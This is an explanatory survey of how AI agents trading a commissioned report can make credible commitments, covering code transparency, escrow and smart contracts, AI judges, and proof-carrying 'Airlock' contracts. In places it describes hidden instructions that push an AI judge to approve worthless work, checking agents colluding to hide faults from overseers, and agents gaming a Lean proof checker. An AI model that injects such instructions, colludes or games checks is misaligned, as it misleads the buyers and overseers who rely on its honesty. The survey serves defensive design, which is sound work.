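Among other interpreters, GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision in 79 of the 81 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. However, eight of the decisions attributed to Fable 5 came from Claude Opus 4.8, which replaced it when Fable's safety filter wrongly flagged the Chivalry document as a cybersecurity risk. A buyer who relied on a named interpreter would want to know about such a substitution.

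This high agreement came from short documents that described their strategies honestly. The interpreter's decision was also final, so nobody could publish Mirror and then take. A seller that runs its own agent could publish one strategy and follow another.

### Partial transparency

If a language model's weights are treated as its program, the other agent rarely learns everything about them. It may be able to send the model test questions, or it may know only which company trained the model. Duclaux and colleagues represent this partial knowledge by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code.

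Let Σ be the set of programs a player might submit. A transparency map τ assigns to each program π in Σ a probability distribution over Σ:

τ(π) = the belief the other side receives when a player submits π

Under full transparency, the belief τ(π) puts all the probability on π. With no transparency, it is the same whatever π the player submits. Under partial transparency, a buyer's program might learn that it has a 0.7 chance of facing an agent that delivers and a 0.3 chance of facing one that doesn't.

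Duclaux and colleagues give each program a caution level α, which determines how it acts on its belief. The program cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least α to opponents it would cooperate with if it could identify them. In the example, a program with α = 0.6 would cooperate with the agent, but one with α = 0.8 would not.

The researchers tested this in the Prisoner's Dilemma with their library of eight programs. They measured transparency from 0 to 1 as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed. When the signals reflected how programs behave and α was 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 produced mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. When α was 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, but programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

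More transparency therefore generally sustained more cooperation, although at low transparency some populations cycled without settling. When the researchers assumed that the undecided proof searches succeed, full cooperation still occurred at high transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold. The exact numbers apply to eight toy programs and are little help in estimating how much a buyer needs to know about a language model.

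Partial transparency can also expose careful players to exploitation. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector when it can read the defector's code. A version that acts on a belief about that code may cooperate with a defector, because the signal can make the defector look like a program that cooperates.

### Cooperation based on similarity

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues let each player see a single number measuring how different the two players' policies are. A policy is a rule for choosing a move based on that number. Under the policies that can support cooperation, a player cooperates if the difference is below a threshold θ and defects otherwise.

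Two players who choose the same threshold policy both cooperate. If one switches to always defecting and the similarity measure detects the difference, the other defects too, so the first gains nothing by switching. A policy that always cooperates can't sustain this equilibrium, because it never responds to defection.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar code, without letting the two sides agree on the text. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves across ten matches of 20 rounds, whereas two CliqueBots written separately would defect if their texts differed at all. But the prompt also suggested tit for tat as a fallback, and the programs could see earlier moves, so some of this cooperation may not have depended on the code being similar.

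Language models can also respond to a similarity score directly. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

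Many of the models treated the score as the probability b that the other player would make the same choice. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the result depends on what they assume happens otherwise:

- If the other player otherwise defects, cooperating pays 3b and defecting pays 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 1/3.
- If the other player otherwise makes the opposite choice, cooperating still pays 3b but defecting pays b + 5(1 − b), so b has to be above 5/7, or about 0.71.

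Kundu and colleagues found that models usually made the first assumption and occasionally the second. GPT 5.4 mini tended to assume that its own choice couldn't influence the other player's move, which makes defecting better at any score.

These responses would be easy to exploit. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted even to scores that were random noise. When models judged similarity by reading other models' reasoning, they consistently rated themselves as highly similar. An opponent might therefore win their cooperation by supplying a high score or imitating their reasoning style.

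Similarity is a poor fit for the report sale in any case, because the seller's agent already knows that the buyer has paid.

### The gap between inspection and action

Readable code is most useful when it determines the outcome without relying on a model's output. If the report already exists, a ten-line program could release it when payment arrives. Someone who understands those lines and knows they will run has good reason to expect delivery.

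If the report still has to be written, the program might instead tell a language model to write it and then send the output. The buyer can read that program in full and learn very little about what it will send, because that depends on the model and prompt it calls. The operator could change the prompt so that the model replies "The data is unavailable" without changing the program's text or hash. An operator could also leave a prose strategy unchanged and replace the model that interprets it.

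Even a program that doesn't call a language model can change after inspection. In the ten-round experiment, each agent planned its next program after reading one that its opponent was about to replace. Only the programs saw the opponent's current code, which the researchers' software gave them at the start of the match. A buyer who reads the seller's code before paying has the same problem as the agents, unless something ensures that the same code runs the next day.

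Reading the code more carefully doesn't make anyone less likely to swap out the agent. Duclaux and colleagues point out that even if nobody changes the agent, tests can deter cheating only if the agent can't tell them from real orders.

Similarity scores also go out of date. Kundu and colleagues note that two agents are exact copies only if they share the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. Two agents with identical weights could score 100% and behave quite differently a day later because one operator changed a prompt.

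Closing the gap requires either an attestation or a trusted third party. The attestation must be made when the program acts and must cover every model and prompt the program calls. The third party must run exactly the programs it received.

### Cooperation against a third party

The same transparency that lets a buyer trust a seller can help two sellers cooperate against the buyer. Suppose two companies offer the report, and competition would push the price down towards the production cost of 40. If each seller's program can read the other's, each can charge 95 on condition that the other does too. A seller gains nothing by submitting a program with a lower price, because its rival's program detects the cut and matches it. The buyer then gains 5 instead of nearly 60.

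Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned about agents meant to check each other's work. Each may be rewarded for reporting the other's faults, yet both may do better if neither reports anything. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperation" means hiding problems from the people who rely on the checks. The transparency that made cooperation possible in their experiments would also make this collusion possible.

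They therefore treat what each agent can learn about the others as a choice for the designer. A seller could show its code to an inspector acting for the buyer without publishing it to competitors. This would reduce public scrutiny but make it harder for sellers' programs to coordinate on price.

### What a human buyer has to delegate

A buyer who can't read code needs both an app that checks which software is running and someone to explain what that software's code does. An independent laboratory or the buyer's own purchasing agent could explain it. The seller's agent should not, because the buyer would have to trust its explanation just as they would have to trust a promise.

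If the reader is a language model, the buyer also has to trust whoever operates it. A seller might hide instructions in its code, such as a comment telling the reader to approve the program. McCauley and colleagues' results on instructions hidden in a tool's output suggest that this is a real danger. Removing comments would help with code, but not with a strategy written in prose, because the model has to read all of the text.

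The buyer could ask several models from different companies to check the code, and pay only if they all approve. This would catch some mistakes made by individual models, but not a trick that fools them all. For a large order, hiring a specialist to examine the code and any models it calls would make more sense, particularly if many buyers can share the cost.

Prose has the advantage that buyers with no technical training can read it themselves. They can see whether "deliver every paid order by the end of the next day" is the rule they want, and notice that it doesn't cover refunds. They still have to rely on others to establish which model will interpret the rule tomorrow and whether that model will follow it.

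## Escrow, bonds and smart contracts

A buyer who can't judge the seller's code can instead make delivery the more profitable choice for the seller. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's 60 and pays the seller only when the report arrives. A bond is money that the seller deposits and loses if it breaks the promise.

A bank, a marketplace or a smart contract can hold the money in either case. A smart contract is code that holds funds and releases them when its conditions are met. It runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single party can rewrite it. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes the contract as "the agreement, the escrow agent, and the court system" at once. Smart contracts are attractive where nobody has authority over both sides. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a setting,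 in which agents from different organisations deal with each other over public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

### The report sale with money at stake

The table compares three ways of paying for the report, assuming that whoever holds the money always knows whether it arrived.

| | Seller delivers | Seller defaults | Buyer's result if the seller defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepayment | 20 | 60 | −60 |
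| Escrow | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Prepayment with a bond of 40 | 20 | 20 | −20 if the buyer receives the bond, otherwise −60 |

Escrow changes the buyer's decision as well as the seller's. The buyer's expected gain is now 40p, where p is the chance of delivery, so the buyer no longer needs p to be at least 0.6. If the seller defaults, the buyer loses only time and whatever else depended on the report.

If the buyer pays first, the seller saves 40 by defaulting, so the bond, like a fine, has to be at least 40/d, where d is the probability that a defaulting seller loses it. If half of all breaches go undetected, that is 80. If the seller is certain to lose the bond, 40 is enough to deter default, but a buyer who receives it after a default is still 20 short of the price. A bond of 60, payable to the buyer, would cover the whole price.

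Both arrangements also change what the operator gains by secretly revising the agent. Re-prompting it to ignore old orders saved the operator 40 under prepayment, but under escrow the operator loses the 20 profit by doing so.

### Whose reward the money enters

The table treats the seller as one party that cares about its total profit, as an operator would. With an episodic agent, tomorrow's instance decides whether to write the report. The release or forfeit affects that decision only if it counts toward the reward for the episode in which the report is due.

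With prepayment, the agent receives the payment of 60 in today's episode and bears the production cost of 40 in tomorrow's. Escrow moves the payment to tomorrow's episode. If the money arrives before that episode ends and the agent's reward counts it, the instance running then gains 20 by delivering. Returning a bond of 80 on delivery works in the same way and leaves the instance 40 better off.

Under escrow, the instance that takes the order no longer earns anything from it, because the 60 arrives after its episode ends. The operator could reward the instance for each order taken, but that would encourage it to accept orders the seller can't fulfil. With a bond, if the instance had to post 80 against a prepayment of 60, it would end its episode 20 down, so it would refuse the sale. The operator therefore has to post the bond itself or leave it out of the agent's reward.

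If the bondholder investigates for a week before taking the seller's 80, the instance that has to keep the promise still saves 40 that night by breaking it. Its episode ends long before the bond is forfeited, so a larger bond would make no difference. An escrow payment that takes a week to clear fails for the same reason. The operator still stands to lose the money, so it could extend the episode until the money settles, or reward the instance the same night if the report passes an internal check. The second option is quicker, but it gives the agent a reason to satisfy the check rather than the buyer.

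Quick settlement doesn't help if the agent's reward ignores money. An agent that earns reward for each customer message it answers loses no reward when the operator forfeits its bond, and writing the report may take time away from answering messages. Xu observes that nobody can fine an agent "in any meaningful way". *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) translates fines into reward penalties for agents that learn, and into operational restrictions for language-model agents. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), nobody knows whether a softer sanction, disapproval from other agents, changes an agent's later conduct, and the effect may differ for an agent created for a single task.

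Most deployed models don't learn from individual sales either. A payment can influence a model with fixed weights only if earlier training or the prompt directs the model to earn such payments. *SYLVA* (2026) combines escrow and forfeitable stakes with models whose weights never change. It gives an agent a score of 1 for work that passes verification, −0.60 for work that fails and 0.08 for declining the task. An agent that maximises its expected score should decline whenever its chance of passing is below 42.5%. A seller could use similar scoring to discourage its agent from taking orders it can't fulfil, provided the agent responds to the score.

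### Contracts compared with other arrangements

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well contracts and three other arrangements help language models cooperate. They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They prompted each model to maximise its own points.

The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Public Goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and the Trust Game. In these social dilemmas, each player is tempted to act in a way that leaves everybody worse off. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price and whoever names the lower one earns a bonus, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.

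The researchers added one arrangement at a time:

- **Repetition:** the same players met again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one.
- **Reputation:** partners changed every round, but each model could see its new partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players could let a third party choose their moves.
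- **Contracts:** players could agree on payments between themselves that depended on their moves.

Scores run from 0 (what players earn when everyone defects) to 1 (what they earn when everyone cooperates). The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
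| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repeated play thus became much less effective when partners varied, and giving the models more information about strangers didn't help. Contracts and mediation had the highest averages, although the published margins of error for mediation and repetition overlap. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, fuller reputation, mediation and contracts can all support full cooperation in theory, so the differences come from how the models used them. Everyone defecting also remains possible under every arrangement.

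The good score for repetition is misleading for an episodic agent, because the models were maximising their total over all rounds. Contracts and mediation don't need a later round. But *CoopEval* tested contracts under ideal conditions. The payments were in the same points the models were trying to maximise, and the software applied them immediately and without error.

The average for contracts also doesn't show the large transfers between players. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have scored if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. An agent can therefore accept poor terms in a binding agreement.

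The Trust Game is the closest match to the report sale. If the first player invests and the second shares the returns, each gets 10. If the second keeps everything, it gets 20 and the first gets nothing. A contract can require the second player to pay 12 if it keeps everything, much like forfeiting a bond. Its payoff then falls from 20 to 8, so sharing becomes the better choice.

Models had to write these contracts themselves, then vote on which proposal to use. In the Trust Game, Claude's proposals made cooperation an equilibrium 83% of the time, but the other models' proposals did so only 50% to 67% of the time. A buyer would be safer with standard terms than with terms the two agents draft.

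### How a public mediator works

A mediator in *CoopEval* is public, meaning that all players know its complete plan before deciding whether to use it. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with the benchmark's payoffs, which are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when one player defects against a cooperator. A suitable plan is:

1. If both players delegate, cooperate on behalf of both.
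2. If only one delegates, defect on that player's behalf.

Delegating to this mediator is never worse than defecting. If the other player also delegates, delegating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. If the other player acts alone, the mediator defects, so delegating yields the same as defecting.

The weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, didn't delegate consistently, which helps explain why mediation scored below contracts in mixed groups. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best move but still picked a move at random to "stay unpredictable".

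In the report sale, the mediator would need to control both the payment and the report. If the report already exists, the buyer and seller can hand both over, and the mediator exchanges them. If the seller's agent still has to write the report, the mediator must also control that agent tomorrow. Otherwise, the mediator can only return the buyer's money. Both sides also have to trust the mediator to follow its published plan.

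### Deciding whether the report is good enough

The software in *CoopEval* has access to every player's move. A smart contract can check that 60 has reached its account, but it cannot check whether a report is good. A person or system outside the blockchain has to supply that information. Programmers call this supplier an oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem.

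A draft standard for agent escrow on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, gives the decision to an "evaluator". Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, set out the terms:

1. The client creates a job and names a provider, an evaluator and an expiry time.
2. The two sides agree on a price, and the client pays it into the contract.
3. The provider submits a reference to the finished work, such as its hash.
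4. The evaluator approves the work, and the contract pays the provider, less any platform fee. If the evaluator rejects the work, the contract refunds the client.
5. If the job expires without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

Virtuals Protocol, which helped develop the standard, had already run a similar system. *The Commerce Layer* (Antoine, 2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that this system handled more than $3 million in transactions across more than 3,400 agents. The post is promotional, so these figures are only a rough guide.

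The standard allows the client to be the evaluator, which reverses the original problem because the buyer can now cheat the seller. A buyer who receives the report and then rejects it keeps something worth 100 and gets the 60 back, while the seller loses the 40 it spent on production. An episodic purchasing agent whose reward counts both the report and the refund would do this. A third-party evaluator who never responds causes the same loss, because the money returns to the buyer when the job expires.

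Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran the *ERC-8183* code on a local copy of the Ethereum system. When the evaluator had full discretion, the escrow paid for all 12 submissions that failed to meet the specification and for only 8 of the 16 that met it. Replacing that discretion with an automatic check stopped all the wrongful payments, but still only 8 of the 16 good submissions were paid until providers could start the check themselves, when all 16 were. The researchers scripted these cases to expose weaknesses, so the fractions don't show how often evaluators fail in practice.

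The automatic check worked because the tasks involved documents whose hashes the software could verify. It wouldn't work for a new report, because nobody knows the report's hash before it is written. Some designs, such as *TessPay* (2026), release money only on proof that the agent carried out the task, but an agent can carry out every step and still write a bad report.

### Human arbitrators and AI judges

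A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Let f be the chance that it approves a worthless report and g the chance that it rejects a good one. Under escrow, writing a good report earns the seller 60(1 − g) − 40 on average, and sending a worthless one that costs nothing to produce earns 60f. Writing the good report is at least as profitable if

f + g ≤ 1/3

So a judge that makes each mistake 20% of the time isn't accurate enough. Three such judges deciding by majority would be accurate enough if their mistakes were independent, because each error rate would fall to 10.4%. Requiring all three to approve would make things worse, because although a worthless report would almost never pass, a good one would fail 48.8% of the time and the seller would lose money by writing it.

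In a forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, developers reported building an evaluator from Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. In their test, two of the models approved the work and the third found the evidence insufficient. The score of 0.667 was below the threshold, so the evaluator rejected the job. With three models, a threshold above two-thirds means all three must approve.

A penalty on top of the escrow can compensate for a weaker judge. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes this combination, with a penalty that depends on how serious the violation is. If the seller also posts a bond of 20, the single judge with 20% error rates becomes good enough, because a good report then earns 4 on average and a worthless one loses 4. However, the judge's mistakes reduce the honest seller's expected profit from 20 to 4.

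Human experts are probably better than AI judges at assessing an unusual report, but an hour of their time could easily cost more than the seller's profit. They are also slower. An AI judge might decide within minutes, but if a human arbitrator takes three days, the payment comes too late to affect an episodic instance. Buyers can still ask for a human decision. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that one blockchain lets a job require a verified human evaluator.

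*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) compared language models with holders of a digital token called UMA, who vote to settle disputes on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Advanced models with controlled access to public information agreed closely with the final results, although they were poor at predicting which questions would be disputed. This agreement doesn't prove that the models or the voters were right. The questions also concerned public events, which are easier to settle from news reports than the quality of a commissioned analysis.

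An AI judge brings back the problem of secret revision. Its operator can re-prompt or fine-tune it to approve everything from a favoured seller without changing the smart contract, which will still pay out as written. Before paying into escrow, the buyer therefore needs the same assurances about the judge's model and prompt that it would otherwise need about the seller's.

The seller can also attack the judge by sending a worthless report with a hidden instruction to approve it, like the instructions McCauley and colleagues tested. If this works more than a third of the time, it is more profitable than writing a real report, even if the judge never rejects good work. Adding judges may not help, because judges that share a model, a prompt or a source of information can fail together, as Sun and colleagues warn.

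Evaluators can also be bribed. A survey of security in agent commerce, also titled *SoK* (2026), lists bribery alongside fake evaluator identities, evaluators that the seller secretly controls, and last-minute substitution of a malicious evaluator. In the *ERC-8183* forum, one participant suggested that evaluators post bonds too, and that they be assigned at random so that clients can't pick their own judge. A bond deters corruption only if the evaluator would lose more than it could gain by judging dishonestly. Someone still has to decide whether an evaluator has been dishonest, and that decision raises the oracle problem again.

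### Changing the contract and stealing the keys

Even an honest judge can't protect the buyer if somebody rewrites the contract. To allow repairs, developers can let the holder of a special key replace a smart contract's code. If the seller holds the key, it could add a rule that pays it the 60 without approval. Crapis and colleagues address part of this risk. Their standard lets clients attach code, called a hook, that runs before and after each step of a job. They advise against hooks that can be upgraded after the job is created, and they don't let hooks block the refund after expiry.

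Code that nobody can change carries a different risk, because its flaws are permanent. This matters more if the agents write their own contracts. *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (2026) found that contracts written by language models frequently had serious security flaws and needed extensive auditing before use. One compromise is to allow upgrades but apply them only to later orders, so the terms of existing sales stay fixed.

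Control of the money also depends on cryptographic keys. The *ERC-8183* contract identifies an evaluator only by its address, and whoever has that address's private key can approve a blank report. Stealing the key therefore has the same effect as corrupting the evaluator. Requiring signatures from several independent key holders makes theft harder, but it adds people who can delay a legitimate payment.

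### The cost of tying up money

Under escrow, the seller can't use the buyer's 60 to cover the production cost, so it has to find 40 elsewhere. With a bond, it has to set aside its own money. The advantage of a bond is that the buyer doesn't need to find the seller after a breach. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies agents that can abandon a damaged reputation and start again under a new identity. An agent can't recover a deposit that somebody else holds by changing its identity. Gatta and colleagues caution that larger stakes also make honest business more expensive and can change how much effort an honest agent puts into its work.

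The expense depends mainly on how long the promise lasts. If prices are in dollars and capital costs the seller 10% a year, a bond of 80 costs it about two cents for one day. A bond of 80 on a single report due in three years would cost 24, more than the seller's profit of 20. For monthly reports, the buyer could instead put each payment of 60 into escrow shortly before that month's report is due. Nobody's money would then sit idle for long, but the escrow would cover only the next report, and nothing would back the seller's promise to deliver the later ones.

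## Checking every action against a formal contract

Escrow returns the buyer's 60 if the report never arrives, but a refund can't undo every breach. Suppose the buyer gives the seller's agent confidential sales figures to analyse, and the agent promises not to pass them on. If it emails them to a competitor, a refund won't make them secret again. The buyer would want something that stops the email from being sent, whatever the agent's rewards, prompt or weights.

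In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose a system in which the agent must prove, before each action, that the action keeps to an agreed contract, and a separate program checks the proof. They adapted the idea from 1990s research on how a computer can safely run a stranger's code.

### Proof-carrying code

The kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system, sometimes has to run code from an untrusted source. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way to do this safely. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, and the author of the code supplies a formal proof that the code obeys it. The kernel checks the proof before running the code.

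*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) explains why this division of labour helps. Finding a proof can be slow and difficult, but the code's author does it once, in advance. Checking the proof is quick, and the recipient has to trust only the checker and its own safety policy. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the code is still safe.

Since nobody can supply such a proof for a whole language model, Ciliberto and colleagues ask for a proof about each action instead.

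### How a proof-carrying contract works

1. The parties sign a contract written in a formal language. It contains clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal that triggers payment, and rules for ending the contract if the agent doesn't reach the goal, usually a deadline and a refund.
2. The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sealed-off environment whose software anyone can inspect. Both parties use attestation to check that software before they sign. The Airlock holds the money, passwords and documents that the contract protects.
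3. To do anything outside, such as sending an email or making a payment, the agent submits a tool call together with a proof.
4. The Airlock works out what the proof has to show. It uses the clauses, a description of what the tool can do, and the information the agent has seen.
5. If the proof is correct, the Airlock runs the call. If not, nothing happens except that the agent gets an error message, and it can then correct the proof or try something else.

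Ciliberto and colleagues call the statement in step 4 the obligation. Let s be the state of affairs before the call, as the contract records it, and s′ any state that could arise during or after the call. For every s that satisfies the clauses and fits what the agent has seen, the agent must prove two things:

- the tool's description allows at least one s′
- every s′ that the description allows satisfies the clauses

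The first condition is needed because a description that didn't cover a call would allow no outcomes for it, and "every outcome satisfies the clauses" would then be true only because there were no outcomes to check. The second condition covers failures, delays and half-finished payments as well as success.

Clauses can also come under threat between calls, so the Airlock runs a control routine of its own. Suppose a contract limits a cloud-computing bill to 1,000 EUR, and the running jobs cost up to 20 EUR a minute and take three minutes to shut down. When the bill reaches 900, the routine can safely wait another p minutes only if

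900 + 20(p + 3) ≤ 1,000

It therefore has to start shutting the jobs down within two minutes, even if the agent does nothing. The agent's proofs must also allow for changes that happen while it prepares them. Each proof expires after a set number of control steps.

### The travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three clauses:

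- The agent commits at most 2,000 EUR, including fees.
- It books only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- It sends the family's passport only to the consulate.

The goal is a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa. The Airlock holds the passport and, separately from the travel budget, the agency's 300 EUR fee. The agency gets the fee once its agent proves the goal is met. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back. The appointed "expert", an AI model with a fixed prompt, rates hotels from photos and reviews.

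The example follows an agent that would rather serve the agency than the family. These are its main calls:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere, which pays the agency commission, for 260 EUR | Rejected, as the hotel has no qualifying rating |
| Rate the Belvedere | 5 |
| Rate the Belvedere again | 5, from the record |
| Rate the Aurora | 8 |
| Book the Aurora for one night at 900 EUR | Booked |
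| Send the passport to an address in an email claiming to be from the visa office | Rejected, as the address isn't the consulate's |
| Claim the fee before the consulate grants the visa | Rejected |
| Claim the fee after all three bookings and the visa | The agency receives 300 EUR |

The Airlock accepts the Aurora booking because the agent can prove, by checking each possible reply, that every outcome is safe. If the booking succeeds, the hotel has a rating of 8, and nothing has been spent yet, so the total is at most 900 EUR. If the booking fails, no clause is broken either.

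In the Belvedere case, the action could result in a booking at a hotel without a qualifying rating, so the obligation is false and no correct proof of it exists. The Airlock's check doesn't depend on information about the commission. It also doesn't depend on detecting that the visa email is a trick, because the address alone makes that obligation false.

The family doesn't have to approve the final payment, so it can't accept the finished arrangements and then refuse to pay.

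### What the theorems guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues prove two main results. One, the commitment theorem, is that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, including while a call is running, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. This follows because the contract starts only in a state that satisfies the clauses, the control routine preserves them, and each accepted proof shows that the next call will preserve them too.

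The completion theorem states that a contract can end in only one of three ways:

- It never starts, because the conditions for starting weren't met.
- It settles, after the agent has proved the goal.
- It terminates under the agreed rules, for example with a refund.

If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a bank will complete the transfer.

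These results depend on seven assumptions. The first four establish that the clauses hold in the contract's records:

1. The checker accepts only correct proofs.
2. Each tool's description includes everything that can happen during a call.
3. The control routine starts the contract safely and preserves the clauses between calls.
4. The Airlock runs exactly the call that the proof concerns.

The next two connect the records to the real world, and the last extends the guarantees to every possible agent:

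5. The records remain true of the world.
6. The clauses and the goal express what the parties want.
7. The agent can't affect anything except through the Airlock.

None of the seven requires the agent to be honest, competent or well trained.

### What the parties still have to trust

The published version uses Lean, the proof language that Duclaux and colleagues also used. According to slides from Lean (2026), its proof checker has independent versions in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and disagreements between them expose bugs. If the Airlock runs several checkers and requires all of them to accept a proof, only one has to be sound.

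A sound checker can still check the wrong statement. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents exploited a Lean submission system by changing the notation, so that a valid proof established something other than what it appeared to. The Airlock therefore writes the obligation itself instead of accepting the agent's version. According to its Reservoir page, *SafeVerify* has a similar purpose and compares submitted proofs with the agreed specification and guards against additional axioms.

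**The sandbox.** The Airlock can protect only what it controls. If the family had also emailed its passport to the agency, the agency's staff could forward that copy to anyone. An agent that runs on an outside company's model sends that company everything it sees, which is one reason to hide the passport's contents from the agent. The refund works only if the Airlock keeps running. Ciliberto and colleagues say that anyone may host it, but a seller that hosts it could switch it off and leave the buyer's money stuck, so an independent host is safer.

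**The descriptions of the tools.** The Airlock protects the budget by recording each payment's maximum amount before it instructs the payment provider, because a merchant might charge the account before confirmation arrives. This works only if the provider enforces the maximum. If the provider allows charges 5% above it, payments recorded as 2,000 EUR could cost the family 2,100 EUR, unless the Airlock adds the 5% to its records. Similarly, a genuine booking confirmation proves that the booking service sent it, but not that the hotel will keep the room.

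Other proposals have the same weakness. *Lean-Verified Handshake* (2026), which uses Lean to verify commitments between agents that can't inspect each other, explicitly assumes a truthful source of outside information. It also gives an example of a source that fails this requirement.

A hotel could write its description to win a high rating from the AI model that serves as the expert. Recording the model's first answer prevents the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets a 7, but it also preserves any mistake in that answer. If the model runs on somebody else's server, the operator could secretly replace it. The same risk applies to the AI judges that decide escrow disputes.

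Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract whose wording requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. Their own travel contract has a similar gap, because three nights in three different cities would satisfy the goal as written. They suggest using AI "formalizers" to explain draft clauses in ordinary language and to search for absurd outcomes that the contract allows. A family that can't read formal logic would have to rely on such a tool, or on a standard contract that experts have reviewed.

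### What exists so far

Ciliberto and colleagues have published code for the system and Lean-checked versions of their definitions and proofs. This is good evidence that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but not that a particular bank, hotel or server meets those assumptions.

The paper reports no test of the system in practice. The travel session is an illustration with simplified proofs. Nobody has measured how often agents can find the proofs they need before they expire, what resources this takes, or whether people can write contracts that mean what they intend. An honest agent could fail a job because it couldn't prove in time that a safe action was safe. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that future tests count completed work as well as breaches, since a system that rejects every call never breaks a clause.

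The published theory also covers only one agent under one contract. Extending it to jobs that pass through several agents, each hiring the next, would take further work.

### Comparison with policy engines

A policy engine is a program that uses fixed rules to decide which calls an agent may make, without requiring proof from the agent. To keep the family within its budget, an engine might cap each of the three nights at 600 EUR, for a maximum of 1,800. But this rule would reject a first night at 900 EUR followed by two at 500, although the total of 1,900 is within the budget. The Airlock would accept all three bookings.

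This example makes policy engines look worse than they are. A better rule would allow a booking whenever the amount already committed plus the new price is at most 2,000 EUR, and it would accept the same three bookings. The engine could check the other two clauses by looking up the hotel's recorded rating and comparing addresses. A well-written policy engine could enforce a contract this simple just as well, without requiring the agent to find any proofs.

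Proofs become more useful when a bad outcome is easy to describe but it's hard to list everything that might lead to it. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. A crash is easy to define, but a policy's author would have to anticipate every situation in which braking, steering or accelerating could cause one. With proofs, the agent has to justify only the action it wants to take now. The researchers also show that if a safe policy would allow a call, that call's obligation is true, so the Airlock could accept it too if the agent finds a proof.

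According to their papers, policy engines such as CaMeL and FORGE also enforce their rules against a malicious agent. So either a policy engine or the Airlock can help a buyer who mainly worries that the seller will retrain or re-prompt its agent. The Airlock can also pay the seller automatically on proof that the work is complete, while a policy engine would need a separate escrow arrangement for this.

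### Promises to refrain and promises to act

The Airlock can fully enforce a promise not to do something, because it can block the forbidden call. It can't enforce a promise to write a report this way, because blocking every bad call doesn't make the agent write the report.

In the report sale, the buyer could place both the sales figures and the 60 in the Airlock. One clause would forbid sending the figures to anybody else, and the goal would be delivery of a report that an agreed expert approves. The agent then couldn't leak the figures through the Airlock, however much a competitor offered. It could still choose not to write the report, because the contract, like ordinary escrow, would encourage delivery but not ensure it.

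The Airlock can carry out some simple acts by itself, such as refunding money it holds, stopping a cloud job, or handing over a finished file on an agreed date. A seller that has already written the report could therefore promise delivery and have the Airlock send it. The Airlock can't protect a promise to deliver a report that still requires an agent's work.

Enforceable restraint can also harm people outside the contract. For example, an Airlock that controlled sales for two competing sellers could hold them to a price-fixing agreement. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that credible commitments can support harmful coordination, and suggest that some contracts might need extra approval or disclosure.

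### Changing the agent after signing

Suppose the operator re-prompts its agent halfway through the travel contract, telling it to send the passport to a data broker. The Airlock rejects the agent's call because the agent can't prove that the broker is the consulate. Fine-tuning or replacing the model wouldn't help, because any agent submitting the call would face the same obligation. To bypass the clauses, the operator would have to change the Airlock, the contract, a tool or the expert, all of which the parties fixed when they signed.

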